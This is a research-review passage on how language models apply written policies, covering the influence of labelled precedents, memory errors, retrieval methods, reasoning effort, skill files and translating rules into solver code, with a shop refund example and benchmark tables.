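The other models varied greatly. Yao and colleagues tested each with two sets of precedents. In the first set, the changed details often concerned a different criterion from the one that made the request a close call. In the second, they concerned only that criterion. The effects are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that the test could not distinguish from zero:

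| Model | Labels, first set | Labels, second set | Facts, first set | Facts, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | +2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
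| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

DeepSeek, Haiku, Sonnet and Luna followed the labels. The test detected no positive effect for Terra or for Opus and Sol, the largest Claude and GPT models. Sol moved slightly away from the labels in the second set.

An average change near zero doesn't prove that labels have no effect on a model's decisions, because increases and decreases can cancel out. In the second set, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

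### The effect of the facts

The facts of the past claims had the opposite effect from their labels. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when shown three stronger claims without labels than when shown three weaker ones without labels. The difference ranged from 13 to 41 points and was among the largest for Opus and Sol, which did not follow the labels.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, discriminative inference, is that the model may compare the cases and notice what the request lacks, such as a complete loss of hot water, even if the policy doesn't require it. The second, contrast bias, is that the stronger claims may raise the standard, so that ten minutes of hot water seems acceptable next to an apartment with no water at all. Contrast bias resembles a 2024 result they cite, in which language models gave documents lower relevance scores after judging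 highly relevant ones.

The data do not separate these explanations. If the model were detecting real shortcomings, the effect might be larger for requests that human annotators would deny, which presumably have more of them. But DeepSeek's facts effect was −25.0 points for those requests and −24.6 points for requests the annotators would approve. The margins of error were about 15 to 18 points, so a sizeable difference could have gone undetected.

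Whichever explanation is right, past cases can still affect the model's judgement after their labels are removed. If the shop's system retrieved several returns of headphones that had arrived broken, the model might be less likely to refund a dropped pair, even if the retrieved cases left out the shop's decisions.

### When a search chooses the precedents

In these tests, the researchers chose which precedents the model saw. To test how much close resemblance mattered, they also gave DeepSeek the precedents of another, randomly chosen request under the same policy. The label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the copying effect that Lyu and colleagues found in much older models. The facts effect was still −16.7 points, so the facts of a past case can matter even when the case is less similar.

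BM25 then retrieved cases from a store of 780 past cases. For 61 of the 65 requests, the top three results were all near-copies of the request. Changing every retrieved label from DENY to APPROVE raised DeepSeek's approvals by 71.0 points. After each request's near-copies were removed from the store, the same change still raised approvals by 25.1 points, much more than with the randomly chosen precedents.

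Yao and colleagues reversed every stored label to simulate mistakes in a company's records. DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the wrong labels, or 15.6 points without the near-copies. They detected no such movement for Opus or Sol.

Opus and Sol resisted wrong labels, but they agreed with human annotators less often when given correctly labelled precedents than when given none. Agreement fell by 19.7 points for Opus and by 15.4 points for Sol, which had matched the annotators 94.9% of the time without precedents.

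An answer that differs from the human one is not necessarily wrong, though. Three annotators judged 40 of the requests using only the policy, then agreed on an answer where they could. The policy did not directly settle 35 of these requests, so the human answers to them are consensus judgements about open questions.

The size of the effects in real use is also uncertain. The researchers wrote the requests and precedents with an AI assistant, and real records would rarely contain three near-copies of a request, all with the same label. The researchers also chose the requests because DeepSeek's judgements of them varied, which may have exaggerated or reduced the effects in other models.

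Even DeepSeek was not consistently undecided on all 65 requests. In 34 further attempts without precedents, only 24 of them kept an approval rate between 25% and 75%. The label effect was 35 points on those and 41 points on the others, so it was not limited to requests on which the model was undecided. But the study did not test requests that the policy clearly settles, such as the one for the silent headphones, where a wrong label might have much less influence.

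### When mistakes become precedents

Reversing every label is an artificial test, since most companies' records are probably mostly right. But a system that stores its own decisions can add new errors and then retrieve them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, another planned the path of a self-driving car, and the third identified attacks on computer networks. Each agent retrieved similar past tasks along with what it had done. The more a past task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output.

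The researchers compared several ways of managing these records, starting from the same store. These are the shares of tasks that the agents got right:

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

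Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, and clearly worse for the first two agents. Keeping only correct outputs worked best, but a company seldom has an answer key. Having a language model approve the outputs was more realistic and helped greatly with hospital records, but the driving agent still did worse than with its original store.

Removing a mistake may not undo its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) studies agents that write general lessons from their past work. A wrong lesson can affect how an agent handles new tasks, and the agent may then write more lessons from those tasks. Deleting the original lesson leaves the later ones in place. At the shop, deleting one mistaken refund from the records would not correct the refunds the model granted because of it.

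### Telling a leading case from a lookalike

Even if every stored decision is correct, the model still has to work out which ones matter. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests this with Korean law. In one of its four tasks, the model receives the facts of a case and a selection of past decisions, and must say whether the selection is right. Wrong selections may include a decision that only looks relevant or leave out one that matters.

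This was the hardest of the four tasks for the thirteen models tested. Their mean macro-F1 score, which gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight, was 0.534, compared with 0.699 for checking summaries of judgments. GPT-5.4 had the best result across the whole benchmark, 0.835.

The models did worst when the selection left out a decision that mattered, with a mean score of 0.293. A model that accepted every selection would score 0.33 if half of the selections were complete, so the result suggests that the models usually failed to notice the omission. Most were small open-weight models, and the test limited each answer to 64 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. Stronger models with more room to compare the cases would probably do better.

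## Do repeated search, longer context or more reasoning solve the problem?

Each of these remedies helps with a particular kind of failure, but none makes a model's decisions dependable. Repeated search can find rules that a customer's message doesn't point to, and a longer prompt can hold the whole policy, so that no rule is missing. More reasoning helps a model work out what follows from the rules and facts it has. But the language model still makes the final decision, so it can pick the wrong rule or misapply the right one.

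### Searching again after each step

A single search can use only the customer's words. The message about the silent headphones would probably bring up rules 2 and 3, which are about electronics. A system that can search again would start with the same results, but the model would then reason about them. Rule 3 exempts faulty items, and silence on one side suggests a fault, so the model searches for rules on faulty items and finds rule 4. A refund is now due, so it searches for how the shop pays refunds and finds rule 5. That rule depends on how the customer paid, so the model checks the order record and finds the gift card.

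Each later search depends on what the model has just worked out. A model that stops searching once it has established that a refund is due will pay the $200 in money, and one that doesn't identify the fault may never look for rule 4.

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests repeated search on RuleWorld, a benchmark of invented rules that no model could know from training. In one question, a big fox with seven "ashen frosts" enters a celestial garden. Under the rules, anything in the garden starves, a starving creature drops three "forbidden voids", and a creature loses two ashen frosts for each void it drops, so the fox has one ashen frost left. The rule about starving creatures shares no words with the question, so a search based on the question alone would probably miss it.

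With 10,000 rules to search, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 19.4% when it searched once, using both embeddings and shared words. Two well-known methods of repeated search, with up to four rounds each, had similar scores. IRCoT, which alternates between reasoning and searching, scored 20.0%, and a ReAct-style agent, which chooses its own searches, scored 18.0%.

Repeated search made practically no difference in this test, but the test was hard for this method. The model dates from 2024, and a stronger one would probably write better queries. The rules are also deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't guess what to search for, as it could if it needed a shop's rule about faulty goods.

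### Training a model to search as it reasons

Yu and colleagues' system, DynaRule, builds the search into the model. An encoder turns each rule into an embedding, and small trained adapters convert the embeddings into the form the model uses to store text it has already read. The model can then attend to a rule much as it attends to words in its prompt.

The team trained the model to write a special search marker before each new reasoning step. The model's internal state at that marker serves as the query. For step *t*, the score of rule *m* is:

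$$a_m^{(t)}=\frac{\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_m}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Here **q** is the query, **k** is the converted embedding of the rule, and *D* is the number of dimensions. The first query comes from the question, and later ones reflect the reasoning so far. The 100 rules with the highest scores replace the previous 100. During training, a rule needed at a different step counted as a wrong choice, so the model had to learn which rules the question required and when to use each one.

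These are the average scores with Qwen2.5-7B. KBLaM and SR-KI are earlier systems that also insert rules into the model's internal state but don't search again at each step.

| Method | 100 rules | 1,000 rules | 10,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules in the prompt | 45.2% | 30.3% | Not tested |
| One search | Not tested | 28.6% | 19.4% |
| KBLaM | 91.2% | 68.9% | 0% |
| SR-KI | 89.6% | 62.7% | 37.1% |
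| DynaRule | 94.8% | 84.8% | 57.0% |

DynaRule also retrieved far more of the right rules. If a step needed two rules, only the top two results counted. DynaRule found 98% of the needed rules in a store of 100 rules and 88% in a store of 10,000. A single search of the larger store found 22%. Retrieval for the first step was nearly perfect at every store size, but it got worse at each later step, and it worsened faster in larger stores.

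The effect on DynaRule's answers was much larger:

| Reasoning required | 100 rules | 1,000 rules | 10,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 100% | 99% | 86% |
| Two steps | 94% | 85% | 56% |
| Three steps | 95% | 63% | 16% |
| Four steps | 83% | 67% | 19% |

The small model probably misapplied some rules that it had found, as well as missing others. Yu and colleagues report that retrieval at each step generally stayed above 80%. If a system had an 80% chance of finding what it needed at each of four steps, it would find everything 41% of the time, well above the 19% in the table.

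The comparison favours DynaRule in some ways, because it was trained on questions of this kind and ordinary retrieval wasn't. On rules that it had not seen in training, its score with 10,000 rules fell from 57.0% to 50.2%. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it. The rules in RuleWorld never conflict, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can pick the rule that prevails when two conflict.

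### Putting the whole rulebook in the prompt

If the policy is as short as the shop's, the simplest remedy is to put all of it in the prompt instead of searching it. Even the company handbooks that Panavas and colleagues used are only 8,000 to 79,000 tokens long, which fits in the prompt of most current models.

Giving the model the full rulebook removes the search, which is a large source of error. In the simulated airline and shop conversations that Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein studied, the best search method put the governing rule in its top ten results for only 36% of the airline decisions and 72% of the shop decisions. A full rulebook also keeps together rules that depend on each other. In the handbooks, a procedure in section 12 may depend on an authority defined in section 4 and a deadline set in section 9. In *Beyond Similarity*, a model given all the Wikipedia rules did better than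 one using any of the similarity searches.

With a longer context, the model still has to pick out the rules that matter. When Yu and colleagues put 1,000 RuleWorld rules in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 72.8%. Although the prompt contained every rule, they scored only 58% and 41% on questions that needed two to four steps.

The team also gave three other models, including GPT-5.1, only the rules that each question needed. They scored between 74% and 90%, compared with 46% to 67% when the prompt contained 1,000 rules. The irrelevant rules therefore lowered the scores considerably, but the models still made mistakes without them.

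Rules may be especially distracting to models. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which irrelevant text misled models most when it closely resembled the text they needed. Much of the irrelevant text in a rulebook closely resembles the relevant rule. For example, the shop's 14-day, 30-day and 90-day limits all concern returns, but only one decides the headphones case.

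An agent also has to keep applying the rules long after it has read them. In the handbook tests, the agents could read the full text, but they then made about 30 tool calls per task. Panavas and colleagues conclude that a handbook works like any other retrieved source, and that its influence fades as messages and results accumulate. They inferred this from reading failed attempts and did not test it by varying how far back the handbook was, but the conclusion fits the cases in which an agent quoted a rule and then broke it.

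Very large collections are a different matter. In τ-Knowledge, agents did worse with all the bank's documents in the prompt than with a search.

### Linking the rules together

A knowledge graph stores information as a network of entities joined by labelled relations. In the shop's graph, rules 4 and 5 could both link to "refund". A system that has found rule 4 could follow the links through "refund" to rule 5, although neither rule mentions the other. This addresses the failure in which a search finds one rule but misses another that changes the outcome.

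Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, built knowledge graphs from the EU's AI Act, a risk framework from the American standards agency NIST, and a list of security risks from the non-profit OWASP. Language models extracted the entities and relations, using seven fixed entity types for one version of the graph and types the model generated itself for the other.

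The researchers wrote 42 questions, from simple lookups to comparisons between documents. For simple questions, the system found the five closest entities and added the neighbours of the top three. For harder ones, an agent explored the graph for up to seven steps. The control was the same model answering without documents.

Both graphs raised the average score of all five models, with gains of 0.17 to 0.55 points on a scale of 1 to 5, as marked by a grading model. The largest and most consistent gains were on lookups, where the graph supplied exact quotations from the policy.

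These results don't show that the graph itself helped. The system also gave the model the original passages from which it had extracted the entities, and the study didn't compare this with ordinary retrieval of those passages. Any method that supplied the right text might have done as well.

The study also provides little evidence about applying rules. Eight questions asked whether a piece of code complied with a policy, and GPT-5 mini already got the top mark on these without any documents. On questions that needed several steps, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, did slightly worse with either graph. It used the tools for exploring the graph poorly, finding an average of 0.5 pieces of evidence per question, compared with 5.9 for GPT-5 mini.

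Differences in wording also remained a problem. For a question about what all three documents require for unbiased training data, one version missed the relevant OWASP entry because that entry was about data "poisoning". A graph can connect two rules that use different words, but only if the program that builds it detects the connection.

### Giving the model more time to reason

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text they generate before they answer or act. More reasoning should help when the model has the rules and the facts but fails to apply the rules to the facts.

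In the bank tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 solved at least twice as many tasks with high reasoning effort as with reasoning switched off, whether it was given the right documents or had to search for them.

Raising the effort of a model that already reasons seems to help much less. Panavas and colleagues ran ten models on their handbook tasks at the default setting and at a higher one. These are the shares of attempts that met every criterion:

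| Model | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% | 21.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.8% | 1.9% |

Seven models improved, two stayed the same and one got worse, for an average gain of 1.2 points. Each score comes from 260 attempts, so for any one model, a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. *DeonticBench* likewise reports that added reasoning effort does not consistently help.

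A test of simple tasks unrelated to policies shows a similar pattern. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on a form of pass^4 with minimal effort and 44.7% with high effort. Going from minimal to low effort produced 78% of that improvement.

Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never looked up, and it can introduce mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8, running at maximum effort, mistook the junior analyst for the financial controller even though it had already retrieved the facts it needed. Panavas and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps only when the model has read the relevant material but missed an inference.

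More reasoning also costs more. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels on tests of mathematics, science and programming. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Models also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. On one programming benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five more tasks at extra high effort than at high, but failed eight that it had solved at high. Each task ran only once per level, so chance may explain this.

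The team recommends starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a check shows that the answer is wrong. That works well for programs, which developers can test automatically. The shop has no such check for a refund unless it can work out the correct amount in some other way.

### Writing the procedure down

A customer-service agent may have the right rules and still act in the wrong order or forget to check something. Skill files, which are written instructions for carrying out a type of task, are meant to prevent this. The shop's file might include instructions to look up the order before discussing a refund, ask whether the item works, and check how the customer paid. By following the last instruction, the agent would learn about the gift card even if no search had found rule 5.

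Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested skill files on τ-Knowledge's 97 banking tasks. They added three files, about 4,600 tokens in total, to the agent's prompt. One gave the conditions and correct order for common banking operations, another covered how to run the conversation, and the third covered how to search the bank's documents. Five models attempted each task four times, using either the gold documents or an embedding search, each with and without the files.

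Overall, the skill files made almost no difference to the success rate. Across all the tests, only the agent with the files succeeded in 73 cases, and only the agent without them succeeded in 71. But the effect depended on retrieval. When the agents were given the gold documents, only the one with the files succeeded in 36 cases, and only the one without them in 49. When they used the search, the counts were 37 and 22. Neither result is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them is. Lim and colleagues conclude that skill files make up for information that the agent lacks and add little when it already has the right documents.

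Adding the files to the search closed only a small part of the gap with the gold documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 52.7% of the tasks with the gold documents, 14.7% with search alone, and 18.9% with search and the files. The search used a small embedding model, and a better one might have narrowed the gap much more than the files did.

The files did improve individual actions. The share of changes to the bank's records with the correct details rose by 1 to 11 points for every model under both kinds of retrieval. This rarely turned a failed task into a successful one, because most tasks require several correct changes.

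Without the files, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed records before verifying the customer's identity in 41.7% of tasks with the gold documents. The files reduced this to 15.6%, but the model's success rate also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. With another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the team tried a program that blocked such changes. None of that agent's 467 changes came before verification, and its success rate did not fall.

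### Learning from corrections

People also have to write and update skill files. An agent could instead write its own notes after staff correct its mistakes. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this on the same bank tasks in *Learning on the Job*. They work at The Memory Company and used its memory system in the test.

The agent attempted each task four times, with BM25 to search the bank's documents. After each attempt, it wrote a short rule stating what to do in that kind of situation, which it could look up later. In one version, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. These are the average success rates over the four attempts:

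| Model | No notes | Notes from verdicts | Notes from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The averages understate how much the agents had learned by the end. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. Its notes also helped Mistral Large, which solved 28.9% of the tasks with them, more than with its own notes.

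But the agents were repeating the same tasks, and the corrections contained the answers. The simulated customer's wording varied, so the agents still had to recognise the situation, but this is much easier than handling a new kind of request. When the agents first attempted later tasks, they had notes from most of the earlier ones but did no better than agents without notes, so the test gives no evidence that the notes help with unfamiliar cases. Tablan and colleagues suggest the notes did not help there because each task depends on its own rule.

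The feedback was also always right. A real shop's corrections may be late, missing or wrong, and a mistaken correction could become a rule that the agent follows for months.

Unlike a past case with only a label, a note of this kind records which facts mattered. But the agent still finds its notes by searching, and Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that a general note can give the wrong result in a case that only looks similar. For example, after a customer returns working headphones too late, the agent might write "when opened headphones come back after 14 days, refuse the refund". If it then followed that note, it would wrongly refuse the customer whose headphones are silent on one side.

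## Does it help to turn the rules into executable code?

When a policy is in plain English, the language model has to work out which rules apply and what follows from them. A symbolic solver can take over most of that work. It is a program that derives conclusions from formally written rules and facts, and it gives the same result each time. The language model translates the rules into logic and extracts the facts of each case, and the solver works out the decision.

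Turning the rules into executable code has made models much more accurate on precise rules such as baggage fees. It has helped less with tax rules, which are harder to translate into code, and it can't settle what a vague word means.

### The returns policy as a program

The shop's policy fits into nine lines of code in the language of Clingo, a solver that Nair and colleagues also used. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and".

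```
limit(90) :- faulty.
limit(14) :- electronics, not faulty.
limit(30) :- not electronics, not faulty.
refund :- days(D), limit(L), D <= L.
fee(15) :- electronics, opened, not faulty.
fee(0) :- not fee(15).
amount(P*(100-F)/100) :- refund, price(P), fee(F).
pay(store_credit) :- refund, gift_card.
pay(money) :- refund, not gift_card.
```

The language model reads the customer's message and the order record and writes down the facts:

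```
electronics. opened. faulty. gift_card. days(20). price(200).
```

The solver derives a limit of 90 days and a fee of 0 from these facts. It returns `amount(200)` and `pay(store_credit)`, which is correct. If the headphones worked and had arrived ten days ago, the same program would return $170.

The solver checks every line for every customer, so it checks the gift-card rule even when the message doesn't mention gift cards. If the code is right, the solver also gets the arithmetic right and applies the exceptions in the correct order.

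### Where mistakes can still enter

The model can mistranslate the rules. If it left out "not faulty" in the line about the fee, the program would charge $30 on these headphones and 15% on every other opened faulty pair. A language model that rereads the policy for each customer might make this mistake only occasionally. But anyone who found the error in the program could correct it for all later customers by changing one line.

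*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a way of finding such errors automatically. A model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, a model tries to identify the step that went wrong and repair it.

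They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A separate program compared the English versions and found 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning in rules that failed the solver's check as in rules that passed. But a rule can pass the check and still be wrong. If the first translation drops "unless faulty", the English version will say only that opened electronics carry a 15% fee, and the second translation will match the first. The missing words show up only in a comparison with the original policy.

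The model can also get the facts wrong. The customer writes that one side makes no sound, and the model has to turn this into `faulty`. If it doesn't, the program will apply the 14-day limit and reject the refund. Clingo treats any unstated fact as false, so if the model left out `gift_card`, the program would pay $200 in money without warning. A safer program would require an explicit yes or no for each fact.

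Finally, the solver treats `faulty` only as a label, so if the customer dropped the headphones, someone still has to decide whether they count as faulty.

### Tax, baggage, immigration and housing

*DeonticBench* (April 2026) compares answering directly and writing code as ways to solve 6,232 tasks. Of these, 376 concern American federal tax, 300 baggage fees, 242 immigration appeals and 5,314 state housing law. The baggage tasks come from RuleArena. Every task includes the rules it requires, so models don't have to search for them.

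The tax tasks come from SARA, a dataset of nine sections of the tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 invented cases (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025, *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*). In 276 cases, the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a section applies to someone. In the other 100, the question is how much tax a person owes. The dataset's creators translated all the sections and cases by hand into Prolog, a logic programming language. A Prolog solver gets every case right with these translations, so a faithful translation is enough to solve the tasks.

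In *DeonticBench*, the models had to produce the translation themselves. For each task, a model either answered directly, wrote a Prolog program containing the rules and the facts, or wrote such a program after seeing examples from the same subject. The team reports results only for a set of hard cases. These are the scores for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025:

| Hard cases | Number | Direct answer | Code | Code with examples |
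|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 80 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Tax, amount owed | 35 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| Tax, yes or no | 30 | 59.5 | 32.3 | 29.5 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 52.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| Housing law | 78 | 20.8 | 39.6 | 43.0 |

The scores for baggage fees and tax amounts are percentages of correct answers. The others are macro-F1 scores out of 100.

Code with examples greatly improved results on the baggage tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more than o3, rising from 6.2% to 85.8%. Without examples, o3 did worse with code than with direct answers. All the baggage tasks use the same airline's policy, so the examples probably gave the models a working translation of the rules that they could reuse. The models that answered directly saw no examples, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the code itself.

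On the yes-or-no tax questions, six of the eight general-purpose models scored at least 15 points higher when they answered directly than with either kind of code. On tax amounts, o3 scored highest of the eight, with 44.4%. GPT-5.2-Codex, a model specialised for programming, did only slightly better, with 45.8%. All these models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

### How much the hard cases can show

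The hard sets are small, so most of these scores are very uncertain. The team estimated the uncertainty by redrawing each set of cases at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and choosing one of the model's several answers to each case. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting scores. For o3 on tax amounts, the interval is about 29% to 60% with code and 20% to 49% with direct answers, so the apparent advantage of code could be due to chance. For baggage, the intervals are 84% to 96% and 26% to 49%, so the difference is clear.

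The team chose the hard cases in a way that puts code at a disadvantage. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write two Prolog programs each for every task, and marked a task as potentially hard if at least one of the six programs failed. Reviewers then removed noisy and ambiguous tasks. The method selects for tasks on which code fails, whether or not a direct answer would have been right. This bias may explain why o3's code scored only about 30 on the yes-or-no tax questions, when random guessing would score about 50 if the answers were evenly split. It also makes the baggage result more impressive and the poor results on yes-or-no questions less informative.

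The team also looked at the hard cases that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 got wrong in every attempt with code. In housing law, more than 90% of these failures came from using the wrong rule or misreading a rule. In the tax cases, the models often had the right rule but recorded a fact wrongly, such as who counted as a dependant. In the baggage cases, most failures were numerical. The solver does arithmetic correctly, so the model had presumably given it the wrong calculation. A model that writes code therefore still has to select the right rule and understand the facts.

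Extra reasoning effort sometimes lowered the score on tax amounts. The team also trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on pairs of problems and correct Prolog programs. With examples in the prompt, its score on hard baggage cases rose from 15.9% to 53.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to as much as 60.4%. But its score on tax amounts stayed below 10% regardless of the training.

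### Programs that give no answer

A crash in a Prolog program can be useful because the system can detect that it has no answer and pass the case to a person. A language model that answers directly nearly always produces a number, with nothing to indicate when that number is wrong.

Jurayj and colleagues measured this on all 100 of SARA's tax amounts, not just the hard ones. Each model either calculated the tax directly or wrote a Prolog program without seeing any examples:

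| Model | Direct: right | Direct: wrong | Code: right | Code: wrong | Code: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56 | 44 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 24 | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 26 | 38 | 10 | 52 |

Only o3 got more answers right with code, but all three models got fewer wrong. Whether this is a good trade depends on what a mistake costs, so Jurayj and colleagues estimated the cost of filing taxes with each system. They counted any overpayment in full, added a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and charged $270 for each unanswered case because the average American spends that much on filing. By this measure, code reduced o3's average cost per case from about $6,430 to $47. GPT-5's cost fell from $299 to $123 even though it solved fewer cases, but the $299 estimate is so uncertain that the saving may not be real.

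They also tried giving the model the hand-written Prolog version of the tax code, so that it had to translate only the facts. A second model picked the five most similar past cases, and the prompt included these with their Prolog translations. Results improved greatly. This seems a safer use of precedents than showing a model past decisions with labels such as APPROVE, because the model uses the old cases as examples of how to write down the facts, and the solver derives the outcome from the rules.

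### Letting the model look things up and calculate

A model can also use code without translating the rules. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *DeonticBench*, put the rules in a file that the model could search with ordinary computer commands, and let it use Python for the calculations. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the hard tax amounts rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%.

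Weaker models got worse. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, and every open-weight model fell almost to zero on the baggage cases. They often used far more tokens to reach a wrong answer. Some failures may have been technical, since a model also got no credit if it took more than ten minutes or hit a software error. Dou and colleagues changed how the models read the rules and how they calculated at the same time, so we can't attribute the stronger models' gains to Python alone.

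### Translating the rules only once

A company wouldn't need to translate its policy again for every customer. Nair and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, translate each policy into logic once. It also produced a form listing the facts that the solver would need. For each case, a weaker model filled in the form without seeing the policy, and the solver did the rest. They compared this with putting all the rules in the weaker model's prompt. These are the shares of cases that two of their four models got right:

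| Task | GPT-OSS-120B, rules in prompt | GPT-OSS-120B, logic | Granite-4.1 8B, rules in prompt | Granite-4.1 8B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Basketball transactions | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

On baggage, the larger model made no mistakes with the solver. Its answers also hardly changed when the researchers reworded the requests, for example by making the customer sound frustrated or adding distracting details. It was right on 98% of the reworded requests with the solver and 27% without it. The method used about a tenth as many tokens per baggage case, because the model didn't have to read the whole policy.

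The tax result is much less impressive. All four models scored 31%, although their sizes ranged from 8 billion to about 120 billion parameters. If the models had been misreading the facts, the larger ones should have done better, so the limit was probably the translation of the tax rules. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations had gaps. Xiao and Cai later found that GPT-6 Luna solved 87% of these tax problems without a solver when graded against corrected reference answers. A strong model that reasons in ordinary language can therefore do far better than a weaker one with an incomplete set of formal rules.

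### Rules that depend on judgement

The workplace task shows why the solver doesn't help with every kind of rule. The model had to classify situations as safe or unsafe under a human-resources policy, with rules such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. These rules have almost no logical structure. The difficult part is judging whether someone's behaviour fits the description, and the language model still does that when it fills in the form, so the solver only repeats the model's decision.

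The word "faulty" in the shop's policy is also open-textured. The shop could replace it with more precise conditions, such as "does not work" and "no sign of impact". That would settle the case of the dropped headphones, but someone would still have to decide whether a small scratch is a sign of impact. More precise conditions can also give bad results. For example, headphones that arrived broken might not count as faulty because of a scratch from the factory.

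Writing the rules as code can expose some ambiguities before customers run into them. When the baggage rules allowed more than one total, the solver returned them all, so Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the cheapest. That instruction wasn't in the policy, which shows that whoever writes the code may end up making policy too.

### Checking contracts against a company's rules

Many company rules are less precise than baggage fees but more precise than a conduct policy. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) tested formal rules on non-disclosure agreements. They work at Fujitsu and built the system they tested. They paired each of 95 guidelines from a company's internal rulebook with each of five real contracts, which gave 475 pairs to check, and the company's legal team verified the correct answers.

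Their system first rewrites each guideline as a more explicit rule. For example, one guideline is about contracts that define confidential information too broadly. The rewritten rule flags a contract if the definition covers written information without requiring a confidentiality mark, covers spoken information without requiring written confirmation, or waives marking altogether. A language model turns the rule into a logical formula and a set of true-or-false questions. When a contract comes in, the system retrieves the relevant clauses, a model uses them to answer the questions, and a solver applies the formula.

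Most of the pairs complied with the guidelines, so a system that never flagged anything would be right 86.5% of the time and find no violations. Malik and colleagues therefore used the F1 score for violations, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged pairs that really are violations, with recall *R*, the share of violations that the system flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On one contract, a model given just the guideline and the contract found 81.4% of the violations, but only 50.2% of the pairs it flagged were real violations, for an F1 score of 62.1 out of 100. The system with formal rules found 86.9% of the violations, and 83.8% of the pairs it flagged were real violations, for an F1 score of 85.3.

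These are the average F1 scores over the five contracts, all with GPT-4.1 as the language model:

| Method | F1 for violations |
|---|---|
| Best retrieval baseline | 42.5 |
| Full contract in the prompt, best of four prompts | 42.9 |
| Formal rules | 73.7 |

The retrieval baselines searched the contract for relevant clauses, but every method received the guideline to apply. The result is therefore evidence about applying a known rule to a long document. It doesn't show how well a system would do if it also had to find the rule.

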